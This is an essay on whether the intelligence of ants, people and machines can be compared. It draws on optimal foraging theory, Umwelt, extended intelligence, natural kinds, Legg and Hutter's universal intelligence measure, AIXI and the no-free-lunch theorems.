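Strategies are easiest to compare within one environment, because one measure of success at one task is enough. An observer can release ants on the same salt pan and measure how far from the nest they end up, or how many survive. The pluralists themselves make this kind of comparison when they judge path integration in a forest.

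An ant also has to divide its time between finding food, staying cool and avoiding enemies, so working out the best way for it to live requires a single measure, or currency, for all three. Early foraging models, from 1966 on, typically used the energy an animal gained per unit of time, which ignores the risk of being eaten while feeding. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston dealt with this problem in a 1986 paper on "the common currency" for behavioural decisions. *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics* gives a slightly simplified version, in which fitness is the resources available for reproduction multiplied by the chance of surviving to use them. Suppose that a fish can gain 10 units of food in open water, with a 60% chance of survival, or 7 units among the weeds, with a 95% chance. Open water provides more energy, but the weeds give the fish higher fitness, 6.65 compared with 6.

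Later models use *reproductive value*, roughly the contribution an animal in a given condition can expect to make to future generations. McNamara, Houston and Collins use it to compare actions. In *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour*, Houston, Fromhage and McNamara express energy reserves, injury, death and reproduction in the same terms. The animal's condition matters because a mouthful of food is worth more to a starving animal than to a fat one.

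Using fitness as the measure also removes most of the worry about human goals, because whether a strategy leaves descendants does not depend on the biologist who chooses to count them. But researchers can seldom count descendants, so they use substitutes such as feeding rate, and Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report frequent debate about which substitute is closest to fitness. If researchers could try substitutes until one fitted the behaviour, every behaviour would look optimal. A substitute deserves more trust when a model that uses it also predicts something new.

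Whether agents mentally compare options in a common currency is a separate question. Sripada (2026) argues in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that people do so in a wide range of decisions. They trade food against money and safety against leisure, and brain imaging shows regions whose activity rises with the value of very different goods. Critics point to learning methods that set how often to take each action without estimating the action's value. For example, such a method may learn only to play each move in rock, paper, scissors a third of the time. Sripada answers that the learner still adds up its rewards on a single scale while learning. The realist does not need to settle this dispute, because one way of foraging can leave an ant more descendants than another even if the ant has no notion of value.

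Comparing the results of different agents also requires a way to match one agent's units with another's, which the definition of an optimum doesn't provide. Suppose a utility function gives an ant's strategy a score of 7. If we multiply every score by 10 and add 5, the strategy now scores 75, but the ant's best strategy is still the same. We can rescale a person's scores in the same way without changing the person's best strategy. But whether the ant scores higher than the person depends entirely on the units chosen for each.

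A project that Griffiths leads with colleagues at three universities attributes the diversity of intelligence to differences in constraints. The Templeton World Charity Foundation illustrates this with swimming. In an Olympic freestyle final, everyone swims in much the same way, whereas Paralympic swimmers have different bodies and each finds the stroke that suits their own. The foundation then extends the illustration to all the Olympic sports, where the objectives differ too. A clock can time both Olympic and Paralympic swimmers, whatever strokes they use, but it can't compare a swimmer with an archer. Performers with different constraints can therefore still be ranked if they share an objective, but ranking them across different objectives requires a common measure.

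The obvious candidate for living things is fitness, since all of them reproduce. But biologists measure fitness in several ways, and Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, shows how much the choice matters. One measure is *R*₀, the average number of daughters that a female has over her lifetime. Another is the rate at which the population can grow,

*r* = ln *R*₀ / *G*

where *G* is the length of a generation. Glazier's example is a deer and a deer mouse, which may have a similar *R*₀ although the mouse breeds much sooner. If females of both species have two daughters each, and a generation lasts four years in deer and four months in mice, *R*₀ is 2 for both. But *r* is about 0.17 a year for the deer and 2.1 for the mouse, so the mouse is about twelve times as fit by this measure.

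Researchers have used population growth rate to compare living things from viruses to mammals, but it does not measure intelligence. Across 42 kinds of organism, the maximum rate is proportional to body mass raised to the power −0.26, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another has roughly one-eleventh of its growth rate. A ranking by this measure would put viruses near the top, and it could not include a chess program, which does not reproduce.

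The pluralists' argument fails because an ant and a person can each have a best strategy even if their results are incommensurable. The realists' last step also fails, because the existence of two separate optima doesn't imply that anyone can rank the ant and the person. Oldenburg and colleagues describe both camps as mistakenly assuming that optimality requires different intelligences to be comparable. In their account, the realists say that optimality "loses its foundation" if they aren't, and the pluralists agree and conclude that there is no optimum.

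### Why optimal agents tie

Realists can try to avoid the need for a common currency by comparing each agent with its own optimum. Take the value of what the agent does, *V*, the value of the best program its machinery could run, *V*\*, and the value of some baseline such as acting at random, *V*₀. Then

score = (*V* − *V*₀) / (*V*\* − *V*₀)

The units cancel, as they do when we say that a glass and a bathtub are both half full. If an ant scored 0.9 and a person 0.6, the ant would be closer to its own best. Pluralists say that judging an agent by its exact circumstances only compares it with itself. In a sense this score does that, but the results are still numbers that can be ranked. The scores depend on the baseline. If *V* is 9 and *V*\* is 10, the score is 0.9 with a baseline of 0 and 0.5 with a baseline of 8.

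A larger difficulty is that every bounded-optimal agent scores exactly 1 under Russell and Subramanian's definition. The slow mail sorter with its 5-second procedure and the fast one with its 7-second procedure both score 1, although the fast machine sorts letters better. A thermostat that always switches the heating on and off at the right moment also scores 1, because no program it could run would do better. It would rank level with a person who made perfect use of a human brain, and above every real person.

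The score therefore measures how well an agent uses its equipment, but not how good that equipment is. An engineer with a fixed machine wants to know the former, but people usually count better equipment as part of intelligence. They do not call a thermostat cleverer than a child, even though the child wastes more of its potential.

Machines can sometimes be compared without a common scale. If one machine can behave in every way that another can, and in other ways too, its best program must do at least as well in every environment and for every utility function. The fast mail sorter can do everything the slow one can, since it can always wait. But a person can plan a route on a map, which an ant cannot do, and lacks the ant's ability to read the polarisation of the sky without instruments. This method therefore cannot rank the two, and the dispute is about cases like theirs.

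Some ecologists believe that living species are equal in fitness. According to what Glazier calls the "equal fitness paradigm", parents of every species produce about the same mass of surviving offspring over a lifetime relative to their own mass, with an energy content of about 22.4 kilojoules per gram of parent. Even a constant figure would be weak evidence that species are equally well adapted, because in any population that is neither growing nor shrinking, each female leaves on average one surviving daughter, whether the species is well adapted or barely surviving. Glazier also doubts that the figure is constant. In data on 361 species of birds and 209 of mammals, it falls as body mass rises, and species of similar size differ by a factor of 100 or more. *Different but equal* adds that a trade-off between long life and many offspring does not in itself make species equally fit. In its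 model, they are equally fit only if the trade-off has a specific mathematical form.

Even if all species were equally fit, some could be closer to their own optimum than others, and many probably fall short of it. Vasconcelos, Machado and Pandeirada (2018) point out that natural selection can move behaviour towards an optimum without making it optimal, because animals work under many constraints. The realists' fourth step, that ants and people come close to the best they could do, is therefore a hypothesis to test one behaviour at a time, and the tie would follow if it held in every case.

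### If every survivor is intelligent

If all optimal agents were equally intelligent, realists would have a problem, because "intelligent" would no longer separate a thermostat from a person. Pluralists have a similar problem, because the word doesn't distinguish anything if it covers every cognitive strategy that has survived evolution.

One reply is that a species can survive because it has a thick shell or lays a million eggs, so survival does not show that cognition was responsible. Even on the pluralists' definition, a species counts as intelligent only if it has cognitive strategies that contribute to its success, and researchers would have to find out whether it does. This requirement rules out some species, but probably not many animals that move about and look for food.

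*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests another way to keep the word "intelligence" useful, by separating individuals from species. Pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but people don't call a particular pigeon intelligent for this, any more than they call a child intelligent for learning to walk, because nearly every member of the species can do it. Any intelligence in homing belongs to the species, which acquired the ability through evolution. By this test, an ant's path integration would not make it intelligent, while an octopus that worked out how to lever a box through a hole might be. But an ability would also stop being a sign of intelligence once everybody had it. If all people could prove difficult theorems, it would be strange to conclude that proving them took no intelligence.

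One can also accept that every survivor is intelligent without concluding that the word is empty. Every physical object has a mass, and physicists still find mass useful because some objects have more of it than others. "Intelligent" would be empty only if intelligence did not vary in degree. Realists can point to differences between species, if they can find a scale for them. Pluralists reject such a scale, but they can still say that one ant navigates better than another, or that an octopus handles a box better after practice. They could then use the word for comparisons within a species but not between species, which may be all they want from it.

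Oldenburg and colleagues propose that pluralists turn to other properties, such as how efficient an agent is given its body and surroundings. This is the same idea as bounded optimality. To say how efficient an ant is, a pluralist has to specify what its body and brain can do, which environments it lives in and what counts as success, and then compare what the ant does with what it could have done. A pluralist who does this has adopted the optimisation framework for each species separately and rejects only ranking species against each other.

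## The environment as the agent meets it

Even if every species has its own best strategy, ranking species would be pointless if they never attempted the same thing, and pluralists think they never do. On their view, a desert ant and a hiker face different problems even when an observer would describe both as trying to get home, because what an agent needs and what it can sense and do are part of its problem. Biologists and psychologists have argued about environments in this way since at least the 1930s, but much of what they found is compatible with comparing species.

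### Worlds that depend on bodies

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal meets it. An animal's *Umwelt* is a closed unit made up of all it perceives, called its perceptual world, and all it does, called its effector world.

Von Uexküll's best-known example is the tick. The female has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her to the tip of a twig. There she waits until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, then drops. If she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. He compares her to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake, because the shape of the mammal and the colour of the leaves make no difference to her.

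A person standing next to the bush shares the tick's surroundings but hardly any of its Umwelt. However, biologists can describe that Umwelt in terms of chemicals and temperatures, which also apply to people. People can also smell butyric acid, which gives rancid butter its odour, so a researcher could measure the smallest amount each species can detect.

In the 1960s and 1970s the American psychologist James Gibson developed the idea of *affordances*, his name for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. The surface of a pond affords support to a water strider but not to a horse. An affordance therefore depends on both the surroundings and the body, but it can still be measured. In 1984 William Warren had short and tall men judge which steps they could climb without using their hands. Both groups judged steps climbable up to a height of about 0.88 of their leg length. This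 limit explains why a 75-centimetre step is climbable for a man with 95-centimetre legs (a ratio of 0.79) but not for a man with 80-centimetre legs (0.94).

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in the 1980s that organisms partly make their environments. They select what matters to them: a stone under a tree is part of the environment of a thrush that breaks snail shells on it, but not of a woodpecker in the same tree. They also alter their surroundings, as beavers do when they build dams. Lewontin put the point in equations. On the view he opposed, organisms *O* change in response to their environment *E*, while the environment changes by its own laws:

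d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)
d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

Lewontin replaced the second equation with

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

so that each side affects the other. If he is right, evolution is not like an exam in which every species answers questions that somebody wrote in advance. This is a good reason to be careful with statements about how well a species has "solved" its niche over thousands of generations. It matters much less in a short test, because an ant walking home does not change where its nest is.

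### Extended intelligence

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, draw a more radical conclusion about context. They claim that intelligence is never a property of an agent alone. It belongs to an *agent-in-context*, which is the agent together with the parts of its surroundings that its performance depends on. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as fragility is a disposition to break.
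2. If something has a disposition, it responds in the characteristic way under the right stimulus.
3. An agent without a suitable context fails at its tasks, even when the stimulus comes.
4. So the disposition belongs to the agent-in-context and not to the agent.

Barack and Jaegle illustrate the reasoning with a battery, a wire and a socket. Connected properly, the three will light any working bulb screwed into the socket. The battery alone will not, and neither will any two of the parts, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to all three together. Philosophers use the word *fink* for something that stops a disposition from showing itself. If a system seems to be its own fink, Barack and Jaegle argue, either we have credited the disposition to the wrong system or there is no such disposition. They call this the *autofink test* and think every agent on its own fails it.

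Barack and Jaegle apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has to get from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He turns at random, retraces his steps and avoids walking into the East River, and he eventually arrives because the street grid limits where he can go. Notto keeps a notebook to help him find his way and succeeds more often. Wotto has gone hiking in the woods and lost his phone. He can only wander and doesn't find his way back to his car. The three men have the same illness but very different results, so Barack and Jaegle count the notebook and the street grid as parts of the system that navigates.

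The grid helps Otto, but it is more doubtful that the grid is part of what is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle raise this difficulty themselves, using the example of a plant. A plant has a disposition to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do it, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Otto might likewise need the grid without the grid being part of the navigator. They call the problem "profound" and admit that the autofink test cannot solve it.

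They answer by adding a *specificity condition*. Something outside the agent belongs to the intelligent system only if the agent needs it for a particular type of task rather than for every type. Otto can't navigate without oxygen, but he can't play tennis or do mathematics without it either, so oxygen isn't part of the system. The street grid is part of the system because it helps him with navigation in particular.

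This condition seems to give the wrong result for the plant. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but it can turn towards the light or draw up water without any, at least for a while. Carbon dioxide would then be part of the system that produces oxygen, which the condition was meant to prevent. Notto's notebook is also a problem. It is part of the system if it contains only directions, but once he adds recipes, birthdays and tennis scores, he needs it for many types of task and it no longer qualifies, even though he relies on it more. Barack and Jaegle concede that some cases will be troublesome, and they do not claim that the two conditions together are necessary or sufficient. A realist can therefore still say that Otto is a poor navigator who gets help from a street grid.

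The disagreement about the boundary hardly matters for comparing Otto with Notto. An observer who times both men on the way to the museum will get the same figures whether or not the grid is part of the navigator. Barack and Jaegle say they would be content if people used the word "agent" for what they call an agent-in-context.

### A toolmaker and a button pusher

Barack and Jaegle think that their thesis makes intelligence incommensurable. They introduce Fred, a master toolmaker of the Mousterian, a Stone Age culture known mainly from Neanderthals, and George, who pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. Fred spent years as an apprentice and then invented ways of making sharper axes than anyone else. George is content with his easy job. George's tools are far better than Fred's and take him much less effort to make. George would also do better on a modern intelligence test, because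 he has had schooling and some half-hearted coaching for exams. He would not have this advantage on a test of the skills that Fred's world required.

Barack and Jaegle think that raising both men from infancy in George's world would not settle how their intelligence compares. Fred's tolerance for failure might still be useful there. But he also succeeded because his family had access to apprenticeships, he could submit to a master for years, and he had fine control of his hands. None of these would necessarily help him in an automated city.

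Comparing the tools is unfair to Fred for a simpler reason. George's machinery keeps producing parts when he isn't paying attention, only less efficiently, so his contribution is roughly the difference between the output with and without his attention, which may be small. Fred's stones would never become axes without him. We can often separate an agent's contribution from the context's by changing one and keeping the other the same. This is harder when the two depend on each other, as Notto and his notebook do, since the notes may be useless to someone who can't read his handwriting.

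Barack and Jaegle use "incommensurability" to mean that any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and a context. There could still be a common measure. Weight, for example, is relative to a body and a planet. An 80-kilogram person weighs about 130 newtons on the moon, while a 15-kilogram dog weighs about 147 newtons on the earth. The dog is heavier in these circumstances, but if we want a comparison that does not depend on them, we can weigh both in the same place.

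A pluralist can fairly object that a person weighs more than a dog on every planet, while the ranking of agents may change with the context. If Fred did better than George in both worlds, he would rank higher even though each needs a world to perform in. But if each did better in his own world, ranking them would require some way of weighing one world against the other. Which case holds depends on the agents and the tasks, and the thesis of extended intelligence does not determine it in advance.

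Barack and Jaegle allow that one agent in one context may do better at a task than another agent in another context, and may even do better over all tasks if somebody chooses how much each task counts. They deny only that any single ranking captures every relevant comparison without such a choice. This is much weaker than the pluralist view that comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

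### Comparing an agent with itself

Oldenburg and colleagues set out a pluralist argument that goes further and is meant to show that two agents can never be compared fairly. According to this argument, a fair comparison must take account of the exact pairing of agent and environment. Only one agent belongs to each pairing, so we would be comparing that agent with itself.

The problem is the phrase "take account of". Officials at an athletics meeting take account of the wind by recording its speed for each long jump, and a strong tailwind can disqualify a jump as a record. They still compare athletes who jumped on different days in different winds. A biologist can likewise report that an ant was walking on bare salt and a hiker in a forest, and then compare how far each ended up from home. The conclusion follows only if taking account of a pairing means using it as the standard for everyone,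 and the fact that each agent's solutions suit its own environment is no reason to do that.

The word "exact" causes a further problem, because no pairing of agent and environment ever recurs exactly. Barack and Jaegle discuss an objection of this kind to their own view. If intelligence belongs to an agent-in-context, then Otto with his notebook in the morning seems to be a different bearer of intelligence from Otto with his notebook in the evening, so we could not compare even the same person at two times of day.

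They reply with an analogy from curve fitting. In the equation of a straight line,

*y* = *mx* + *b*

In the equation *y* = *mx* + *b*, the parameters *m* and *b* determine the line, while the variables *x* and *y* change from point to point along it. If *m* is 2 and *b* is 1, the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) are on the same line. Changing *m* to 3 gives a different line. Some features of a context, they suggest, are like *x* and can change while the agent-in-context stays the same. Others are like *m*, and changing them produces a new agent-in-context.

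They do not say which features are variables and which are parameters. They say that their view is consistent with treating every feature as a parameter, in which case the morning and the evening Otto would be different after all. Their reply shows that we can compare Otto at different times *if* the time of day is a variable. But a biologist could treat species as a variable and use the same reply to defend comparing ants with people, and the analogy does not rule this out.

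The choice of variables depends on the research question. A researcher comparing how reliably ants from two colonies get home will treat the individual ant and the day as variables. A researcher studying how well path integration works over long distances can treat the species as a variable too.

### Natural kinds and analysts' descriptions

Pluralists would answer that this assumes several species share a problem, such as "path planning". They regard path planning as an analyst's description, not a natural kind. Oldenburg and colleagues explain that a natural kind would have to exist independently of any particular agent.

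In *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, the philosopher Alexandria Boyle (2023) points out that disputes of this sort are common in research on animal minds. Rats will free a companion from a cage, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Optimists interpret this as empathy. Sceptics want evidence that the rats act because their companion is distressed, and the optimists reply that even human hugs would fail so strict a test. Because both sides accept the same observations, it is unclear what would settle the dispute.

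Boyle adopts the philosopher P. D. Magnus's account of natural kinds, on which a category is natural for a scientific domain if scientists cannot predict and explain successfully in that domain without it. Different domains can therefore need different categories. Her example is the bears of Alaska's ABC islands, which come from interbreeding between polar bears and brown bears, can breed with both, and are brown. They count as polar bears in genetics but not in ecology, because their way of life is different from that of polar bears. Neither classification is arbitrary, but whether the bears are polar bears depends on the domain.

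Boyle thinks the same is true of mental capacities such as mental simulation, which is roughly running through possible events or actions in the mind. In people it involves the hippocampus, a part of the brain that cuttlefish and the Go-playing program AlphaGo both lack. Someone who studies human brains will probably say that neither has the human capacity, while someone who studies a wider range of minds may need a category that includes people, cuttlefish and AlphaGo. Boyle regards asking whether animals have a capacity, without specifying a domain, as something like a category mistake. Within a domain, she expects a fairly definite answer except in borderline cases.

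If Boyle is right, we can ask whether the category "path planning" helps us explain and predict, and it need not be either a problem that exists apart from all agents or a mere invention. Path integration does rather well. A biologist who knows that an animal relies on it can predict that the animal will head the wrong way after someone carries it sideways, and that its errors will grow with the length of the trip. "Path planning" also covers trail following and map reading, so it supports fewer predictions, and the pluralists may be right to distrust it. "Memory" is similarly broad. We can describe even *episodic memory*, the memory of particular past events, in terms of brain tissue or more abstractly as a way of processing information, and the abstract description may include more animals.

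Some philosophers of biology would classify abilities by ancestry instead. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), Carrie Figdor argues that scientists should identify cognitive abilities across species as comparative biologists identify body parts, by descent rather than by function or likeness to humans. Biologists count a narwhal's tusk and a human canine as the same kind of tooth, although a narwhal does not chew with its tusk. On this approach, path integration in ants and in people would be the same ability only if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and a chess program would share no ability with any animal.

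This is a sensible way to study how minds evolved, but a ranking by performance doesn't need it. The wings of bats and insects evolved separately, but an engineer can still measure how much lift each produces.

Coelho Mollo describes intelligent behaviour without referring to ancestry. He requires a notion of intelligence to be *species-neutral*, meaning that it doesn't favour any species from the start, and to be neutral about whether a system evolved or was built. A test that treats language or chess as the mark of intelligence is not species-neutral.

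But a neutral definition does not necessarily provide a neutral test. He calls behaviour flexible if it changes *appropriately* in new circumstances, and he grants that we can judge this only in light of a system's body, needs and surroundings. Hiding under a rock may be an appropriate response to a shadow for a crab and a strange one for a person. The definition applies to every species and accommodates much of what pluralists say about context, but it does not provide a set of circumstances in which to test a crab and a person together.

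### What makes two problems the same

For the purpose of comparison, two agents face the same problem if the same result counts as success for both. We must be able to state that result without mentioning a particular body or method. "Return to the place you started from" meets this condition, but "follow the chemical gradient" doesn't because it specifies a method.

The result must also be something that both agents are trying to achieve. Researchers can easily get this wrong, as a study of chimpanzees shows. In *How to Apply the Concept of Umwelt in the Evolutionary Study*, Bueno-Guerra (2018) reports that she and her colleagues let chimpanzees choose between a "bad" person, who had hit somebody, and a "good" one, who had stopped the fight and consoled the victim. The chimpanzees showed no uniform preference overall, but young males consistently chose the person who hit. She suggests that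 they may have seen that person as a strong and useful friend, because males look for allies at that age. If so, the young males were choosing an ally rather than making the moral judgment the researchers meant to test.

Both agents also need to be able to perceive the problem and act on it, but they can use different senses and movements. Bueno-Guerra argues that results from different species can be comparable if the stimuli and actions have the same function for each. To signal a reward, a researcher might use high and low sounds for one species and red and green lights for another, much as a comprehension test could use Braille for one reader and print for another. Researchers have had tortoises choose by touching a screen with their noses, and bees by flying into one of two chambers. But the type of stimulus may change how an animal processes the information, in which case the researchers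 would have to show that the species organise what they perceive in similar ways.

Finally, the problems must be equally hard, or we must know how their difficulty differs. Comparing difficulty often involves choosing a measure. Suppose an ant misses its nest by 1 metre after a trip of 100 metres, and a hiker misses the car park by 50 metres after walking 5 kilometres. The ant did much better in metres, but both missed by 1% of the distance travelled. The two agents have the same problem whichever score we use, but we still have to decide which one to use and why.

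These conditions do not make every pair of agents comparable. An octopus returning to its den could join the ant and the hiker in a test of homing, but a program that only plays chess could not. Describing all four as trying to reach a goal would be too broad, because it would make homing and chess the same problem and would not specify what to measure.

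## Combining many environments into one ranking

Getting home across bare sand and getting home through a forest are the same problem by these conditions, but an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. We have to combine the two results to say how well it navigates in general.

Two hypothetical navigators, A and B, each get a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably they find their way home in each place.

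| | Desert | Forest | Average | Average if forest scores are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

With equal weights, A leads B by 0.55 to 0.50. But if we score the forest out of 2 instead of 1, B leads by 0.85 to 0.65, even though neither navigator's routes have changed.

We can also vary the weights. If the desert has a share *w* of the total weight and the forest has the rest, the averages are

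A: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*
B: 0.3*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.4*w*

so A leads only if *w* is more than about 45%. Doubling the forest scores has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the desert's share from a half to a third. Anyone who chooses the units has therefore already chosen the weights, whether they meant to or not.

Some comparisons need neither. One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A third navigator, C, scores 0.2 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest. A and B both dominate C, whatever the units and weights, but neither dominates the other. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A pluralist who thinks that desert scores and forest scores have no common measure can still accept this ranking, because it only compares results within each environment. However,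 A would no longer dominate C if C did better in even one further environment.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to fix the weights for every agent and every environment at once. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) models an agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a number, the *reward*, and the agent replies with an action. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns a reward, so a different goal means a different environment.

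One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If a correct guess earns ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on, an agent that always guesses one can expect a total of 0.5, while an agent that always guesses zero can expect 0.25.

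The *universal intelligence* of an agent is a weighted sum of such totals:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, which the formula treats as a policy.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. The sum runs over all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
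- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

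There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. A person who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer, and agents that expect simple patterns similarly score higher under these weights. The weight depends on how simple the environment is, not how easy it is for the agent. For example, a very complicated environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is as easy as possible, but has a low weight.

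The limit on total reward also settles how to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to get 0.9 on every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by requiring the rewards in each environment to add up to no more than 1, so the discount on late rewards has to be built into each environment.

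Bounding the rewards between 0 and 1 also puts every environment on one scale. Before weighting, a total reward of 0.5 for getting home counts as much as 0.5 for winning at chess. Pluralists deny that such a common scale exists, and the formula assumes one without justification. The sum even includes versions of the same environment with all the rewards halved, and each version's weight depends on the length of its description.

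Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only "asymptotically", which makes it difficult to build a practical test from it.

### The agent with the highest score

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. It starts by using each environment's weight as its degree of belief that it is in that environment. It revises these beliefs with each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but computable agents can come as close to its score as we like.

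AIXI maximises a weighted average of expected reward across environments, and can do very badly in particular ones. People sometimes describe it as the agent that does best in every environment, which no agent could do. Suppose two environments both begin with a choice between two doors. In one, the left door leads to the full reward and the right door to nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it chooses, so whichever door it opens, it gets the full reward in one environment and nothing in the other. AIXI opens the door with the higher expected reward under its weights.

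AIXI doesn't always make up for such failures later. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof by Laurent Orseau that in some computable environments AIXI does not come to act optimally even in the long run.

### No free lunch

If weights that favour simple environments seem arbitrary, one could consider only a finite number of problems and weight them equally. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, apply this approach to searching for the best of many options, such as the cheapest route or the strongest design. They show that all search methods do equally well on average across every possible way of assigning values to the options, provided that they never examine the same option twice.

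A small example shows why. Each of three boxes may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds the first coin in the first box they open in four of the arrangements, in the second box in two and in the third box in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins. Opening the boxes in any other order gives the same figures. Choosing each box based on what was in the previous ones makes no difference, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

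Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods tie when their performance is averaged over all problems. Pluralists can cite this result to support their view that no strategy is best everywhere. But methods that tie are comparable, and averaging their performance requires a common measure of success. A pluralist who rejects such measures therefore cannot use the theorems to show that strategies are equally good.

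The usual reply is that the real world is nothing like a uniformly random one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that how much such a theorem matters in practice depends on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's assumptions fit them. Almost all long strings of bits are patternless, in the sense that fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. If the environments agents meet were like that, learning would be useless. But when a desert ant misses its nest, it searches in loops, and this works because the nest is usually nearby. If the nest were equally likely to be anywhere on the salt pan, the ant would have no reason to search close by first.

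This reply justifies unequal weights, but not any particular set of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's relating of intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments below that level. An agent could therefore get a high score while failing in nearly every environment. But the no-free-lunch theorems suggest that weighting every environment equally would be no improvement. Alexander's objection is more serious if the environments that matter to us, such as forests and cities, are among the complex ones.

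### When the weights change

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In theory, choosing a language means choosing a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. That number is the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, and they expected it to be small for reasonable machines.

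A one-bit difference in description length can reverse a ranking. If the desert takes one bit less to describe than the forest, it gets twice the weight, and navigator A leads 0.67 to 0.43. On a machine with a built-in instruction for generating trees, the forest might take one bit less than the desert, and then B leads 0.57 to 0.43.

Leike and Hutter proved that some choices of machine have far more drastic effects. Suppose AIXI's first action is to step left. We can define an environment in which stepping left first brings no reward ever, and any other first step brings the full reward forever. If we give this environment 99% of the weight and divide the remaining 1% among all environments in the old proportions, every environment still has some weight, so the weights meet the formal requirements. But AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while every agent that begins differently scores at least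 0.99.

A similar method can favour any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing. This time the special environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the favoured policy, but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. When this environment has enough weight, the favoured policy scores almost as high as any policy can.

Leike and Hutter call such weights a *dogmatic prior*, because an AIXI that starts with them follows the policy to avoid the threatened punishment, unless it expects the policy to earn almost nothing. It never tests whether the threat is real, because that would require deviating from the policy. When rewarded for predicting the next bit correctly, such an AIXI might be right only a third of the time, whereas tossing a coin would be right half the time. It can even score close to the minimum on the original measure.

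Requiring that a short program can translate between such machines and an ordinary machine might not exclude them. For a dogmatic prior that controls AIXI whenever it expects a reward above 0.01, the translation needs at most 7 bits in one direction.

Dominance does not depend on weights, so changing the machine does not affect it. But Leike and Hutter proved that if we count all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. If agent A does better than agent C in some environment, there must be a situation in which the two act differently. We can then define an environment that leads both agents into that situation, then gives full reward forever to an agent that does what C does and nothing to an agent that does anything else. C beats A there, so A does not dominate C. This environment is not complicated, so leaving out the most complex environments would not help.

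C therefore ranks below A if we count only the desert and the forest, but not if we also count a place that rewards C's mistakes. This is the best formal support for pluralism so far, because it removes every ranking by dominance, but it depends on treating that place as a fair test of navigation.

Leike and Hutter describe their results as "entirely negative". They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine, although it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. They also call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by studying how easily machines imitate one another, but found that the method could not produce one. Judging machines by how easily an ordinary machine can imitate them would still require deciding which machine is ordinary.

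Leike and Hutter identify one nontrivial standard of optimality that does not depend on the machine. An agent meets it if its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. AIXI does not explore enough to meet this standard, but a variant that explores more does. Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is a good one, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where even the best possible reward is very low. The variant must also try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

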